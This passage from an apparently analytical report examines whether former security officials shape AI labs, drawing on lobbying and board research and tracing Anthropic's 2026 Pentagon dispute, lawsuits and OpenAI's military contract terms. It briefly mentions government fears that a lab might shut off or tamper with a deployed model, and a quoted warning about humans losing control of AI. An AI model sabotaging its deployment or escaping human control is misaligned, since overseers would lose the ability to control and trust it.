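
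This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of connected and unconnected companies, since well-run companies may attract both famous directors and large contracts. But a new Congress also changes what the government buys, and companies whose products suit Republican priorities may already have had more Republicans on their boards. Comparing companies within the same industry only partly solves this problem.

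Lobbyists provide a cleaner test of what a political connection is worth. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) followed lobbyists who had worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the revenue they brought in immediately fell by 24 per cent and did not recover. In a 2010 column about the same research, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the loss at 20 per cent, or $177,000 a year.

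Lobbyists still know how the Senate works after a senator they are connected to retires, so their loss of revenue must come mainly from losing that contact. An early draft of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), reports that revenue had not been falling before the senators left. This is evidence against the explanation that the lobbyists had already been losing clients for years because their senators were losing influence. Revenue also dropped in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly.

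The other 76 per cent of a lobbyist's revenue does not necessarily come from expertise, because former staff still know other senators and many other people in Congress. Revenue also measures what clients are willing to pay, and they may pay for meetings that achieve nothing.

These results suggest that AI labs can lose their government contacts when officials leave office. Nakasone lost one when Timothy Haugh was dismissed from the NSA, much as a lobbyist does when a senator retires. A bipartisan council like Anthropic's spreads that risk.

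Contacts can also be valuable without a formal role. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) studied former congressional officials who joined lobbying firms but did not register as lobbyists. The firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20 per cent when these officials joined. This evidence is less convincing than the evidence from departing senators, because firms may hire more people when business is already growing. But it suggests that someone like Dan Driscoll, OpenAI's senior counsellor, could be valuable to a company even without a vote.

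### Retired officers and bigger contracts

*Political Connections and Government Contracting* (Cumming, Javakhadze and Suleymanov, 2024), a study of public purchasing around the world, is the research closest to the hiring of generals. It found that defence contracts were worth about 40 per cent more when a company's management included former military personnel from the country awarding the contract. The difference was 88 per cent for former officers of high rank and 26 per cent for lower-ranking ones.

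In the Pentagon study, Luechinger and Moser found no sign that share prices moved more when companies hired the most senior former appointees. Both results may be right, because one concerns soldiers and the size of contracts, while the other concerns mostly civilian appointees and the value of the whole company. A company that hires a general may win a bigger contract that adds little to its profit.

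Cumming and colleagues found that government contracts won with political connections increased companies' value in less developed countries but reduced it in more developed ones. These contracts also led companies to invest their capital less efficiently, particularly local contractors in rich countries. An executive who is proud of a large military contract may not notice that the engineers would have made the company more money working on something else.

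The effect was also larger for foreign companies, at 54 per cent, than for domestic ones, at 29 per cent, presumably because a foreign company has fewer other ways to get to know a defence ministry. The domestic figure is the better comparison for an American lab selling to the Pentagon. If it wanted to sell to the British or Japanese armed forces, it might gain more from hiring one of their retired officers.

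Ağca and Igan (2023), in *The Lion's Share*, studied what happened when American defence spending rose unexpectedly. Companies that lobbied won defence contracts about a third larger than those of companies that didn't, and Ağca and Igan found similar evidence for companies with connected boards. The extra money went mainly to companies with limited ability to support the Pentagon efficiently, and through contracts that received less scrutiny. This suggests that these companies won more money because of favouritism more than merit, though Ağca and Igan do not rule out merit and say their data cannot prove cause and effect.

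Frontier labs fit only half of that description. The Pentagon's flexible prototype agreements with them may have received less scrutiny than a contract for a new tank would. But the Pentagon had good reasons to want the labs' most capable models, regardless of who sat on their boards.

A company can also profit from an official before it hires her. Luechinger and Moser describe the case of Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force purchasing official. In return for a well-paid job at Boeing, she agreed to an inflated price on a contract to lease tanker aircraft and gave the company confidential information about a competitor. A researcher who compared Boeing's contracts before and after she arrived would have missed the favour, or even counted it as evidence that she made no difference.

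### French executives who saved jobs before elections

The clearest case of a company changing its own behaviour to suit the government comes from France, where senior civil servants commonly go on to run large companies. None of the research above shows such a change.

In *The Cost of Political Connections*, Bertrand, Kramarz and colleagues (2018) studied French companies' factories and other workplaces between 1987 and 2002. They classed a chief executive as connected if he had served in a minister's *cabinet*, which in France means the minister's personal team of close advisers. They found that about 11 per cent of chief executives had worked in the civil service, but that these executives ran companies holding more than 60 per cent of the assets on the French stock market.

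French mayors are more likely to win re-election when local employment is rising. In election years, companies with politically connected chief executives created more jobs, opened more plants and closed fewer than other companies did. The difference was largest in cities where the race was close.

The timing makes this persuasive. Connected companies were larger than others, and the state had once owned some of them. Those differences might explain why a company always employs too many people, but they do not easily explain why it delays closing a plant until after an election, and does so mostly in towns where the mayor might lose.

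Schoar writes that the executives did favours for politicians across party lines, and that mayors with more political clout received more of them. The executives seem to have acted less out of ideology than out of a habit of being useful to people in power.

*The Cost of Political Connections*, published in the Review of Finance, found that companies with connected chief executives got little in return. They did not receive noticeably larger local subsidies or tax breaks, and their return on assets (profit relative to what the company owns) was 1 to 2 per cent lower than that of other companies. Companies that replaced an unconnected chief executive with a connected one had a return 2.2 per cent lower than companies that chose another unconnected one. Schoar and her colleagues suspect that the connected executives were using company money to improve their own standing among the political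 elite.

The evidence on profits is weaker than the evidence on elections, because a company in trouble might choose a chief executive with friends in government. The economists had no data on government contracts, but total sales were no higher at connected companies, so any hidden reward through contracts was probably small. In their Review of Finance paper, they also consider whether the elections merely prompted lazy managers to open plants they should have been opening anyway. That is unlikely, because closing a plant and facing the unions takes more effort than leaving it open.

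This finding is the best evidence from any industry for the state-influence explanation. The executives had spent years in the same offices as the politicians. Without needing an order, they acted against their shareholders' interests to help these politicians, most of whom could not offer the company anything. A lab might similarly keep engineers on an unprofitable project because an agency likes it.

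But the French executives ran their companies. A chief executive can decide alone to keep a plant open, and the other directors may never learn why, whereas a director in Nakasone's position would first have to persuade several colleagues.

French politicians can also influence companies that have no former officials in charge. Delatte, Matray and Pinardon-Touati, in *Private Credit under Political Influence*, examined lending by private banks between 2007 and 2017. When a powerful incumbent faced a contested election, lending to local businesses rose by 9 to 14 per cent that year. The banks that lent more then won a larger share of the profitable business of lending to local public bodies. The banks were formally independent of the state, but politicians controlled business the banks wanted. A government can influence a company through contracts as well as through an ally on its board, and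 if an AI lab had both, it would be hard to tell which had affected its decisions.

### China forces officials off company boards

Before 2013, Chinese companies commonly appointed officials as independent directors. On 19 October that year, as part of an anti-corruption campaign, the Communist Party issued what researchers call Rule 18, which barred party and government officials from the boards of listed companies. It also covered officials who had retired within the previous three years. *China's Anti-Corruption Campaign and Financial Reporting Quality* (Hope, Yue and Zhong, 2019) describes the many resignations that followed.

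This was close to ideal for researchers because the party made the decision for all the companies at once. Companies usually choose when to appoint or drop a director, and they may do so because they expect their fortunes to change, which makes it hard to tell whether the choice caused any change that follows. If directors who were officials were valuable, the companies about to lose them should have fallen in value.

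The studies disagree about whether shares in the affected companies fell when the rule came out. *Politically connected boards, value or cost* reports that they rose, and concludes that official directors had cost shareholders more than they were worth. Zhang (2019), in *Value of Politically Connected Independent Directors*, found that the shares fell around that date. When the directors resigned, the shares rose by more than they had fallen, especially at companies that the state did not own.

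Zhang attributes this pattern to political risk. Once the rule existed, a company with an official on its board was breaking it and might become a target of the campaign until the official left. If so, the share price is weak evidence of what the director had been doing for the company. Zhang also found that the companies' operating performance did not change after the resignations, which suggests that the officials had not been bringing in much business or doing much harm.

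Statistical problems may explain part of the disagreement. In the American study of Pentagon appointees, the 85 hires were spread over many days, so the effects of unrelated news tended to cancel out. Rule 18 applied to every Chinese company on the same day, so anything else that moved the market that week could affect hundreds of connected companies at once. Researchers studying the rule can therefore easily reach different answers by choosing slightly different dates or comparison companies.

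Even a clear result would not have shown why share prices moved. Shares might rise after an official leaves because the government can no longer interfere, or because the company no longer pays for an expensive and useless director.

China's experience is a warning to American labs that an official who protects a company can become a liability when political leaders change their minds. This happened to SentinelOne when Trump turned on Chris Krebs.

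### Soldiers and career officials as directors

Most of this research concerns politicians and political appointees. Nakasone was a career officer, and people like him may behave differently on a board.

The management researchers Stevo Pavićević and Thomas Keil noticed that many American directors had served in the military, including at companies with no defence business. They argued that military culture gives people a lasting respect for accountability, and found that boards with such directors were more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor results, according to ScienceBlog. This supports the idea that former officers bring an outlook with them, but that outlook concerns how to treat a failing boss, not what the Pentagon wants. Many of these directors probably served for only a few years as young adults, which is quite different from running the NSA.

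Career officials are also far more common on boards than the older studies suggest. When *The Obscure Directors* counted bureaucrats and political advisers as well as politicians, the share of politically connected companies in its international sample rose tenfold. Countries with stronger institutions appointed more bureaucrats and fewer former ministers. Bureaucrats added more value in countries with institutions of middling quality than in those with weak or strong ones. If that holds for the United States, a retired intelligence chief may be worth less to an American company than a similar person would be elsewhere.

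### How far the findings apply to AI labs

This research would be hard to repeat on AI companies because it needs large samples. Even with 85 hires, Luechinger and Moser only just detected an average effect of less than 1 per cent. A large technology company's shares can move by 2 per cent on an ordinary day, so nobody could pick out the effect of appointing one general. OpenAI had no listed shares when Nakasone joined its board, and Anthropic's began trading on 19 November 2026, after it had chosen its trustees and council.

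The labs' histories are also short. The lobbying study works because senators leave office regularly, and economists can track what happens to dozens of their former staff. The labs have had several security officials for only about two years, under two presidents. Almost no labs lack such ties, so there is little to compare them with.

The French results also depend on former officials who ran companies, and no former security official runs OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters, and their reputations depend more on their models than on their standing with politicians. The nearest American parallel is Dina Powell McCormick, the former deputy national security adviser who is now Meta's president. Her job is probably a better place to look for a similar effect in American AI than Anthropic's council.

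Research on unregistered lobbyists provides some evidence that unpaid or part-time advisers benefit their employers, but the studies don't examine whether such advisers sway employers in the government's favor. It is much harder to measure whether a retired CIA official's remark at a council meeting made Anthropic's executives more willing to sell to intelligence agencies than whether a company keeps a factory open before an election.

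The greatest difference between the labs and the companies studied may be how much they and the government need each other. A company that makes warships has few customers besides governments, and a French bank wanted the business that local politicians could hand out. The labs earn nearly all their money from other customers, and only a handful of companies can offer the Pentagon a frontier model. A lab should therefore be less eager to please officials and have less need of a general to introduce it to them. But a government with little to offer a company can still threaten it, and the studies of contracts and subsidies measure only rewards.

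## What did Anthropic's ties do in its dispute with the Pentagon?

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to shut Anthropic out of military work unless the company dropped two limits on how the armed forces could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth carried out the threat. By then the company's council of eleven former officials had existed for six months, and Richard Fontaine had been a trustee for eight. The dispute is the best available test of how such people help or harm a lab when it disagrees with the government.

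### Two limits the Pentagon had lived with

Both limits were contract terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed many uses that its ordinary policy did not, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision.

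Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the policy. Its engineers cannot see what the military asks Claude, and they cannot alter a model or switch it off once it is running on military systems.

The Pentagon accepted these terms for about two years. During that time its vetting agency, DCSA, examined Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. The Pentagon recorded no concern about Anthropic as a supplier before March 2026.

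The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he thought AI made things possible that Congress had not foreseen when it wrote the existing laws.

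Anthropic's agreement to drop the other restrictions comes closest of anything in the dispute to what the state-influence explanation predicts. The company agreed within months of recruiting a council that included a former acting defence secretary and a former deputy director of the CIA. Such people could easily have told the executives which restrictions officers found pointless. But the Pentagon was also a large customer asking for better terms, and companies make concessions to large customers even when no former officials advise them.

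On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in all its contracts for AI services. That made it much harder to arrange a quiet exception for Anthropic, no matter who asked for it.

Amodei handled the negotiations himself, exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to March. In one January email he expressed "tremendous respect and deference" for the Pentagon's expertise, and he repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier if it preferred one. A former official might have advised him to take this deferential tone, but any good lawyer might have given the same advice.

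Two misunderstandings made the dispute worse. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a meeting on 4 December that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role" in military operations. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

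Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. A retired official with friends at the Pentagon might have been able to settle either matter by phone, but nobody has reported that one tried.

### Three days in February

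On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

If Anthropic did not accept, he would declare it a supply-chain risk. That designation means that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the supplier's use in government work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits. Lin later pointed out that using that law would have meant treating the company as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

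Anthropic's council seemed well suited to winning help from Congress, since Roy Blunt and Jon Tester had been senators and Mike Kuiken and Josh Hodges had advised congressional leaders. Several senators did object to the ultimatum, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight*. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said the Pentagon was trying to break a contract it had signed. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, asked "why in the hell" the two sides were arguing in public.

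Blunt and Tester had served alongside Peters and Tillis, but there is no sign that Blunt or Tester prompted them to speak. Senators had their own reasons to care about mass surveillance and Congress's role. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee and the most important senator in this matter, was relaxed. He expected the two sides to settle and said that the Pentagon had other sources if they didn't.

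Anthropic had also just gained a connection to Trump's circle. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined its board on 13 February, eleven days before the ultimatum. Newspapers were already covering the quarrel, so the appointment looks like one we would expect from a lab in political trouble if the access explanation is right. The timing may be a coincidence, since companies usually take months to recruit a director.

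Amodei answered publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" give the military what it wanted. It is unclear whether the board voted on the refusal. There is no sign that Fontaine or the other trustees tried to change the company's course by replacing directors.

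At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products at once, though the Pentagon and others would have six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which on its face covered work unrelated to defence.

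Within hours, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with help from Anthropic's tools, Duffy recounts in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

### The council members' old agencies cut Anthropic off

Anthropic's advisers had once held powerful positions at many of the agencies that had to carry out Trump's order. David Cohen had been an under secretary at the Treasury, which announced it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Fontaine had worked at the State Department, where staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby had each run the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, which sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

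Lin's ruling allows a rough comparison between agencies. She found that eight civilian agencies, including Treasury, State and Energy, had issued final orders to stop using Anthropic's products. Commerce, NASA, Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had taken steps that she did not consider final. None of the council members had held their main government posts at those five agencies.

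The pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if old colleagues had been shielding Anthropic. But thirteen agencies are too few to prove anything, and officials have little room to do favours when the president has issued a public order. Contacts probably help more with getting a first meeting than with persuading an official to defy the White House.

On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation, and Anthropic received it the next day. He relied on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms and again as the company became more hostile in the press.

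Yet Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, two days after he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. He emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic could talk directly to the official most involved in blacklisting it, so it did not need a retired official to carry messages. It needed someone who could change Hegseth's or Trump's mind, and it had no one who could.

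The formal notice was narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei said it covered Claude only where customers used it as a direct part of their military contracts, and Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. But Lockheed Martin said it would follow the administration's direction and use other models (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

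### Who defended the company?

Neither Fontaine nor any member of the council is known to have commented publicly on the dispute or reported to have mediated in it. This is weak evidence that they did nothing, because a remark in an interview or at a conference may have gone unnoticed, and private advice would leave no public record.

The advisory council's members had good reasons to be discreet. Michael's memorandum cited public statements by Anthropic's chief executive and "others associated with the company" against it, so an adviser who defended Anthropic on television might have added to the case against the company. Some members also had other interests to protect. Patrick Shanahan was on the board of Leidos when he joined the council, and Leidos is the kind of large military contractor that Hegseth was ordering to stop dealing with Anthropic. After what had happened to Chris Krebs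 and SentinelOne, anyone with a clearance could also see the risk of annoying the president.

Fontaine's think tank held a public discussion of the dispute on 10 March. Its executive vice president, Paul Scharre, called the designation contradictory because the military had used Anthropic's tools in its operations in Iran, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump’s ‘Messy Public Breakup’* (2026). Scharre is an authority on autonomous weapons, so he had good reason to discuss the case regardless of who employed him.

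Former officials outside the company were much more vocal. On 5 March a group that included Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA and NSA, and retired Army, Navy and Air Force leaders wrote to Congress to express "serious concern". They argued that lawmakers had created the power in order to protect the country from foreign adversaries, and that using it to punish an American company for keeping its safeguards was "a category error". The text in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* describes the signers more broadly, as leaders in national security, business, civil society and technology.

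Hayden does not belong to Anthropic's council or its trust, but it is less clear whether all the other signers were independent. Because they include business and technology leaders, some could easily be people who invest in Anthropic or sell its products, which would make their support less impressive than Hayden's.

Anthropic's most surprising defender was Paul Nakasone, OpenAI's best-connected director. OpenAI had just agreed to supply the classified systems from which the Pentagon was removing Claude, so he was criticising a decision that had brought his own company business. On 2 March, three days after Trump's order, he told a conference in California that the country needed both companies. He warned that singling out one American company could undo decades of work by the Pentagon to win Silicon Valley's trust, according to Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* (2026).

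Nakasone, whose appointment to OpenAI's board had alarmed Snowden, publicly opposed the Pentagon in its first open clash with an American AI lab. He did not behave like someone representing Hegseth's interests in the industry, though his public stance doesn't show how he votes in private. OpenAI also had its own reason to worry about a government that can blacklist an AI company within a week.

Former officials also supported Anthropic in court. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists fifteen outside briefs supporting the company on 22 April alone, including three from former officials. Leon Panetta, who ran the CIA and the Pentagon under Obama, filed one with the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. A group of "former senior national security government officials" filed another, and former service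 secretaries (the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force) filed the third.

Neither Panetta nor Hayden has a seat at Anthropic. The docket does not list the members of the larger group, but most of Anthropic's council would fit the group's description, so it may have included members of the council.

The former service secretaries filed their March brief together with retired senior military officers, but the docket lists the April version under the secretaries alone. The clerk may have shortened the title, or the Pentagon's threat against Senator Mark Kelly five months earlier may have made the retired officers more cautious, since they risk similar treatment and former civilian secretaries do not.

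Only one outside brief on the docket took the Pentagon's side. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wrote it and set out the argument again in August in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of something the military depends on, because commanders then cannot be sure what they have. That is a serious point, and a former defence official on Anthropic's council might well agree with it.

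### The government comes back for Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced a project to use its new Mythos model to defend software against hackers. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials, and they discussed how to work together on Mythos. Around the same time the NSA and NASA reportedly began using the model, and the White House budget office was preparing rules that would let other agencies do so.

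In February Trump wrote that the government did not need Anthropic's technology and would never do business with the company again. Seven weeks later his staff were discussing a partnership. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that on 19 May government lawyers defended the blacklisting in court while other officials worked out how to adopt Mythos.

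Anthropic's ties may have helped here. Dave Luber, a council member, had run the NSA's cybersecurity directorate and would have known whom to call about a model that was useful against hackers. But the NSA would have wanted Mythos anyway. Anthropic was also offering the government free help with securing critical software. By then a court order had suspended Trump's ban, so the agencies could accept.

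The recovery did not extend to the Pentagon's leaders, who reaffirmed the designation in the first week of June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). In September, Michael was still calling the company a supply-chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so part of the department was using Anthropic's newest model while its leaders treated the company as a risk.

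### Two courts reach opposite conclusions

Anthropic had to sue twice because the Pentagon had used two laws. One lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from the military's national security systems. Anthropic challenged its designation under that law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, before Lin in California. Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

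| | California case | Washington case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's contractor ban and the designation | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 Act |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin suspends all three | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins on most claims | 25 September: the Pentagon wins, 2–1 |
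| Latest known step | The government says it will appeal | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. The government dropped that claim after Anthropic showed that it lacked the access to do this, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

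That left the government with one argument that applied only to Anthropic, that the Pentagon could not trust it. The access explanation, which holds that former officials lend a lab their credibility, fails here. Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance, the NSA's former head of cybersecurity and two former officials who had overseen the nuclear stockpile, yet Hegseth's Pentagon told a court that the company might sabotage its own product.

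The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the Pentagon. When it refused to suspend the exclusion in April, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial loss for one company against judges interfering with how the military obtained AI in wartime. In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They thought balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

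The former officials' briefs did not persuade the majority. Panetta and other former officials tried again in October, urging the full court to take the case, as did a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

By 20 November the full court had still not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to do so, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless something has changed since then, Anthropic entered December with a split result. Lin's ruling lets civilian agencies use Claude and lets contractors deal with Anthropic on other work, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude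 out of its own information systems, including those that contractors help run.

### Neither obedience nor protection

The dispute is evidence against the simplest version of the state-influence explanation. Anthropic had eleven advisers, a trustee and a new director with White House experience, but it still refused a direct demand from the defence secretary. It refused even though it believed it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

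The refusal also had benefits. More than a million people a day were signing up for Claude in the first week of March, and many employees and customers admired the stand. Amodei could not have counted on any of that on 26 February, but he would have known that staff might leave if he gave in. A lab's leaders may fear losing their best researchers to a rival more than they fear the Pentagon.

The state-influence explanation may still hold in a subtler form, in which former officials bring in the outlook of the agencies they served. In this dispute, that outlook did not match Hegseth's. Hayden, Panetta and Nakasone, all former national security officials, opposed what he did to Anthropic. If the council members thought the same, they could have strengthened Amodei's resolve while remaining loyal to the institutions where they had spent their careers. But some of Anthropic's defenders may have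 objected to the punishment without endorsing the two limits, and may privately have wished that the company would sign.

Anthropic's refusal was also narrow. Amodei had already agreed to drop most of the restrictions and held out over two exceptions. He said the limit on autonomous weapons was mainly about what Claude could do reliably, so a better model might remove that objection. Critics who think the company already belongs to the security establishment can reasonably point to how much it conceded. The council may have helped produce those concessions, but Michael's demands explain them just as well.

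Anthropic's ties did not prevent the ultimatum, soften Trump's order or keep the council members' former agencies from obeying it, and the access explanation also has to account for that. Things may have been worse without the ties. Hegseth, for instance, never used the Defense Production Act. But there is no evidence that anyone talked him out of it, and he had a simpler reason to drop the idea, because another lab was ready to take the contract.

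The people who most visibly helped Anthropic, including Hayden and Panetta, did not sit on its board or advisory council. They could speak freely partly because Anthropic was not their client, and a judge or senator would have discounted the same statements from a member of its council. A lab that recruits a respected former official as an adviser may therefore lose that person as an independent witness.

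## Do labs with more security ties defer more to the government?

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, it had recruited more former security officials than any other frontier lab. OpenAI had recruited fewer, but one of them, Paul Nakasone, had a vote on its board. OpenAI agreed to classified work within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. It had begun to open up to the military before Nakasone joined, however, so the agreement may not be evidence that one director matters more than a dozen advisers.

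### OpenAI's rules on military work

When OpenAI rewrote its usage policies on 10 January 2024, it dropped an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models, though it still forbade customers to use them to develop weapons or injure people. After The Intercept reported the change, OpenAI said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop.

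Nakasone was still running the NSA that month and joined OpenAI's board five months later. Will Hurd, the former CIA officer, had left the board the previous summer. So no former security official on the board could have voted for the change that made OpenAI's later agreements possible.

OpenAI took bigger steps after Nakasone joined. In December 2024 it agreed to help the arms maker Anduril improve systems that defend troops against drones, and in June 2025 it won its first large Pentagon contract. He might have argued for both and reassured colleagues who were nervous about military work.

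OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon on classified networks came on 27 February 2026. Sam Altman said it reflected OpenAI's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. The clauses OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes", which is the wording Anthropic had rejected, even though OpenAI's principles sound like what Anthropic had asked for.

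OpenAI relies more on engineering to enforce its limits. It supplies its models only through the cloud, with safety software that it runs and updates itself, and does not put them on devices in the field, where they might control an autonomous weapon. OpenAI says this lets it check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines, whereas Anthropic's engineers could not see what the military asked Claude. Still, software that can flag a request to choose a target may not be able to tell whether someone obtained a file of Americans' phone records lawfully.

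Outsiders have disagreed about how much OpenAI gained. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's deal as similar to Anthropic's earlier one, while Duffy questioned OpenAI's claim that it had secured all of Anthropic's safety terms and more. OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract, so it is hard to say who is right.

*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Altman spent the weekend answering hostile questions on X and admitted that the "optics don't look good". By Monday 2 March he had negotiated additions to the contract. OpenAI says that these rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and that the Defense Department's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, cannot use the service without a new agreement. If Nakasone was meant to get the NSA, his former agency, access to OpenAI's models, he had not done so after twenty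 months on the board.

On 8 July, OpenAI announced a set of principles in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). OpenAI says the central question is "who gets to decide how governments use AI". It answers that accountable democratic institutions should decide, and warns against leaving the decision to a small group. This position is close to the Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic was trying to make decisions that belonged to the government. But OpenAI also set its own limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to the news site NeuronFeed.

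Nakasone may have influenced the principles, but OpenAI had other reasons to write them. In the month before the announcement, it had agreed cyber defence partnerships with EU institutions and eight allied countries, including Japan, Germany and Australia. Each partner would want to know what the company would and would not do for a security agency. Dan Driscoll, whose job at OpenAI focuses on America's allies, joined in November, after these partnerships were agreed.

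### What Nakasone has said as a director

Nakasone has said little publicly about his work at OpenAI. When he joined, he said he looked forward to helping make artificial general intelligence safe and beneficial. He made his most revealing remarks on 2 March 2026, at the California conference where he defended Anthropic.

He said there that the government's surveillance powers must stay within the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, certain presidential orders and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The clauses OpenAI had just published tie the Pentagon's intelligence work to nearly the same list. This is the closest match between his public views and a company decision. But it is weak evidence that he shaped the contract, because any intelligence lawyer would have named those laws.

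According to Axios, he also said that Americans instinctively see government surveillance as bad, and that "we have to have that trust in us". By "us" he meant the NSA and the rest of the intelligence community, which he had left two years earlier. A director who still calls his old agency "us" probably brings some of its outlook into the boardroom, as the state-influence explanation predicts. But that outlook led him to criticise the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and to insist that the agencies obey the law.

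Nakasone also urged legislators to think critically about how to monitor the military's use of AI. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) describes an initiative, launched in August, to help the bodies that oversee security agencies understand the AI those agencies use. The idea may have come from Nakasone, but it would also have appealed to a company whose Pentagon deal had drawn heavy criticism.

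Nobody has publicly attributed a particular OpenAI decision to Nakasone. Altman announced the Pentagon agreement, defended it and negotiated the additions. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) twice asked for models to be delayed, but Nakasone's votes are not public. It is also unclear whether the SSC reviewed the agreement on classified networks. Not For Private Gain quotes the committee's task as overseeing "model development and deployment", which would seem to cover the agreement.

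Paul Christiano, who joined the SSC in September and also advises the government, seems likely to make the committee more cautious. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of humans losing control of AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. If the Pentagon wanted a model quickly and Christiano thought it unsafe, it would be hard to predict his vote from his government job.

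### Five companies and their military terms

The table compares OpenAI's record with those of its competitors. "None known" means that no comparable tie has been publicly reported.

| Company | Security tie | Military terms | Response to requests for model access or restraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Former NSA director votes on the board and SSC; former Army secretary advises | Accepts "all lawful purposes"; cloud only; added limits on domestic surveillance | Agreed to government safety testing in 2024; reportedly paused cryptography research in 2026 |
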